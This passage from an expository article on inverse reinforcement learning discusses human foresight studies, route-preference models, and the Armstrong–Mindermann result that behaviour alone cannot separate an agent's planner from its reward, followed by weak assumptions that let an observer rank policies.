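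In a more recent test with people, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) changed the planning rule. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* used data from 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 driving on a simulated highway. The researchers trained several policies on one shared reward. Each policy counted rewards explicitly over a different number of steps and used a learned estimate for everything after that. A separate network set the weight of each policy in each state.

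| Task | Correct predictions, standard method | Correct predictions, variable foresight |
|---|---|---|
| Crossing the road | 54.9% | 64.7% |
| Highway driving | 62.9% | 71.8% |

The standard method was adversarial inverse reinforcement learning with a soft-optimal planner. All predictions were for maps or traffic scenarios left out of training. The improvement is evidence that people's foresight varies, although mixing several policies also makes the model more flexible. The shared reward was consistent with the one from the standard method, so the new rule seems to have changed the predictions more than the inferred reward. The participants' true rewards are unknown, so the test can't show which method inferred them more accurately.

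Whether assuming the wrong rule matters depends on how the reward is used. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) describe a route-preference model that was fitted to 110 million Google Maps trips and improved route quality by 16 to 24 percent. Such recommendations require good predictions for roads and trips similar to those in the data. It is harder to predict the effects of an unprecedented policy, such as a large cut in Denmark's tax on new cars, which economists also use rewards to do. An observer who fitted past behavior perfectly with the wrong rule could still get that prediction wrong, as in the changed version of the choice between X and Y.

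### Inferring the rule along with the reward

An observer who doubts the standard rules might try to learn the demonstrator's rule and reward together. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behavior alone can't separate the two. They call the rule a planner, which can be any function from rewards to policies. Every reward is compatible with every policy, because for any policy there is a planner that produces it whatever the reward.

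Neither more data nor observing the agent in other environments helps separate the planner from the reward, because the observer sees only the behavior the two produce together. Without an assumption about the planner, any policy the observer chooses on the agent's behalf could have at least half the largest possible regret.

A natural response is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Any explanation has to contain enough information to generate the policy, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest description of the policy itself. Three useless explanations come close to this minimum:

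- The agent has zero reward and a planner that always produces the observed policy.
- The agent gets a reward of 1 for each observed action and takes whatever pays most immediately.
- The agent loses 1 for each observed action and takes whatever pays least immediately.

Simplicity also doesn't determine the sign of the reward. Reversing both the reward and the planner's response to it leaves the policy unchanged and adds little to the program's length. The agent in the first two-state example could like staying in state 2 and pursue its reward, or dislike staying there and act against its own interests.

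Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a sensible account of a person would be longer than the useless explanations, because it has to specify how strong each bias is and when it applies. Their evidence includes disagreement between cultures about what counts as rational. The result on signs shows only that the two explanations differ in length by at most some constant. Even a ten-bit difference would make the longer one about a thousand times less likely, if each additional bit halves an explanation's prior probability.

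They conclude that the observer needs assumptions that don't come from behavior, and hope that a few weak ones will be enough to infer the rest. The robustness results support that hope for some purposes. For example, an observer who knows only that the demonstrator's most frequent actions are its best ones can find the optimal policy without knowing the formula for the action probabilities.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) makes a similarly weak assumption about a demonstrator that is still learning, requiring only that its average shortfall from the best policy goes to zero. In general, the observer can then learn nothing about the reward beyond the preferred action in each state. Assuming that the learner is Boltzmann-rational gives bounds on the error in the whole reward, and these bounds depend on how often the learner visits each state. But the paper notes that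 a perfectly Boltzmann-rational learner would already have to know the exact value of every action.

Under assumptions between these two, the observer can rank some suboptimal policies. In the first two-state example, suppose the observer knows that the demonstrator plans with $Q^*$ and makes a mistake less often the more value it loses, in the same way in both states, but doesn't know the exponential formula. The demonstrator errs 38 percent of the time in state 1 and 18 percent in state 2, so a mistake must lose more value in state 2. "Always stay" makes the mistake in state 1 and "always switch" makes it in state 2. If both starting states are equally likely, the two policies have the same expected discounted number of mistakes. The observer can therefore tell that "always stay" is better, but not by how much.
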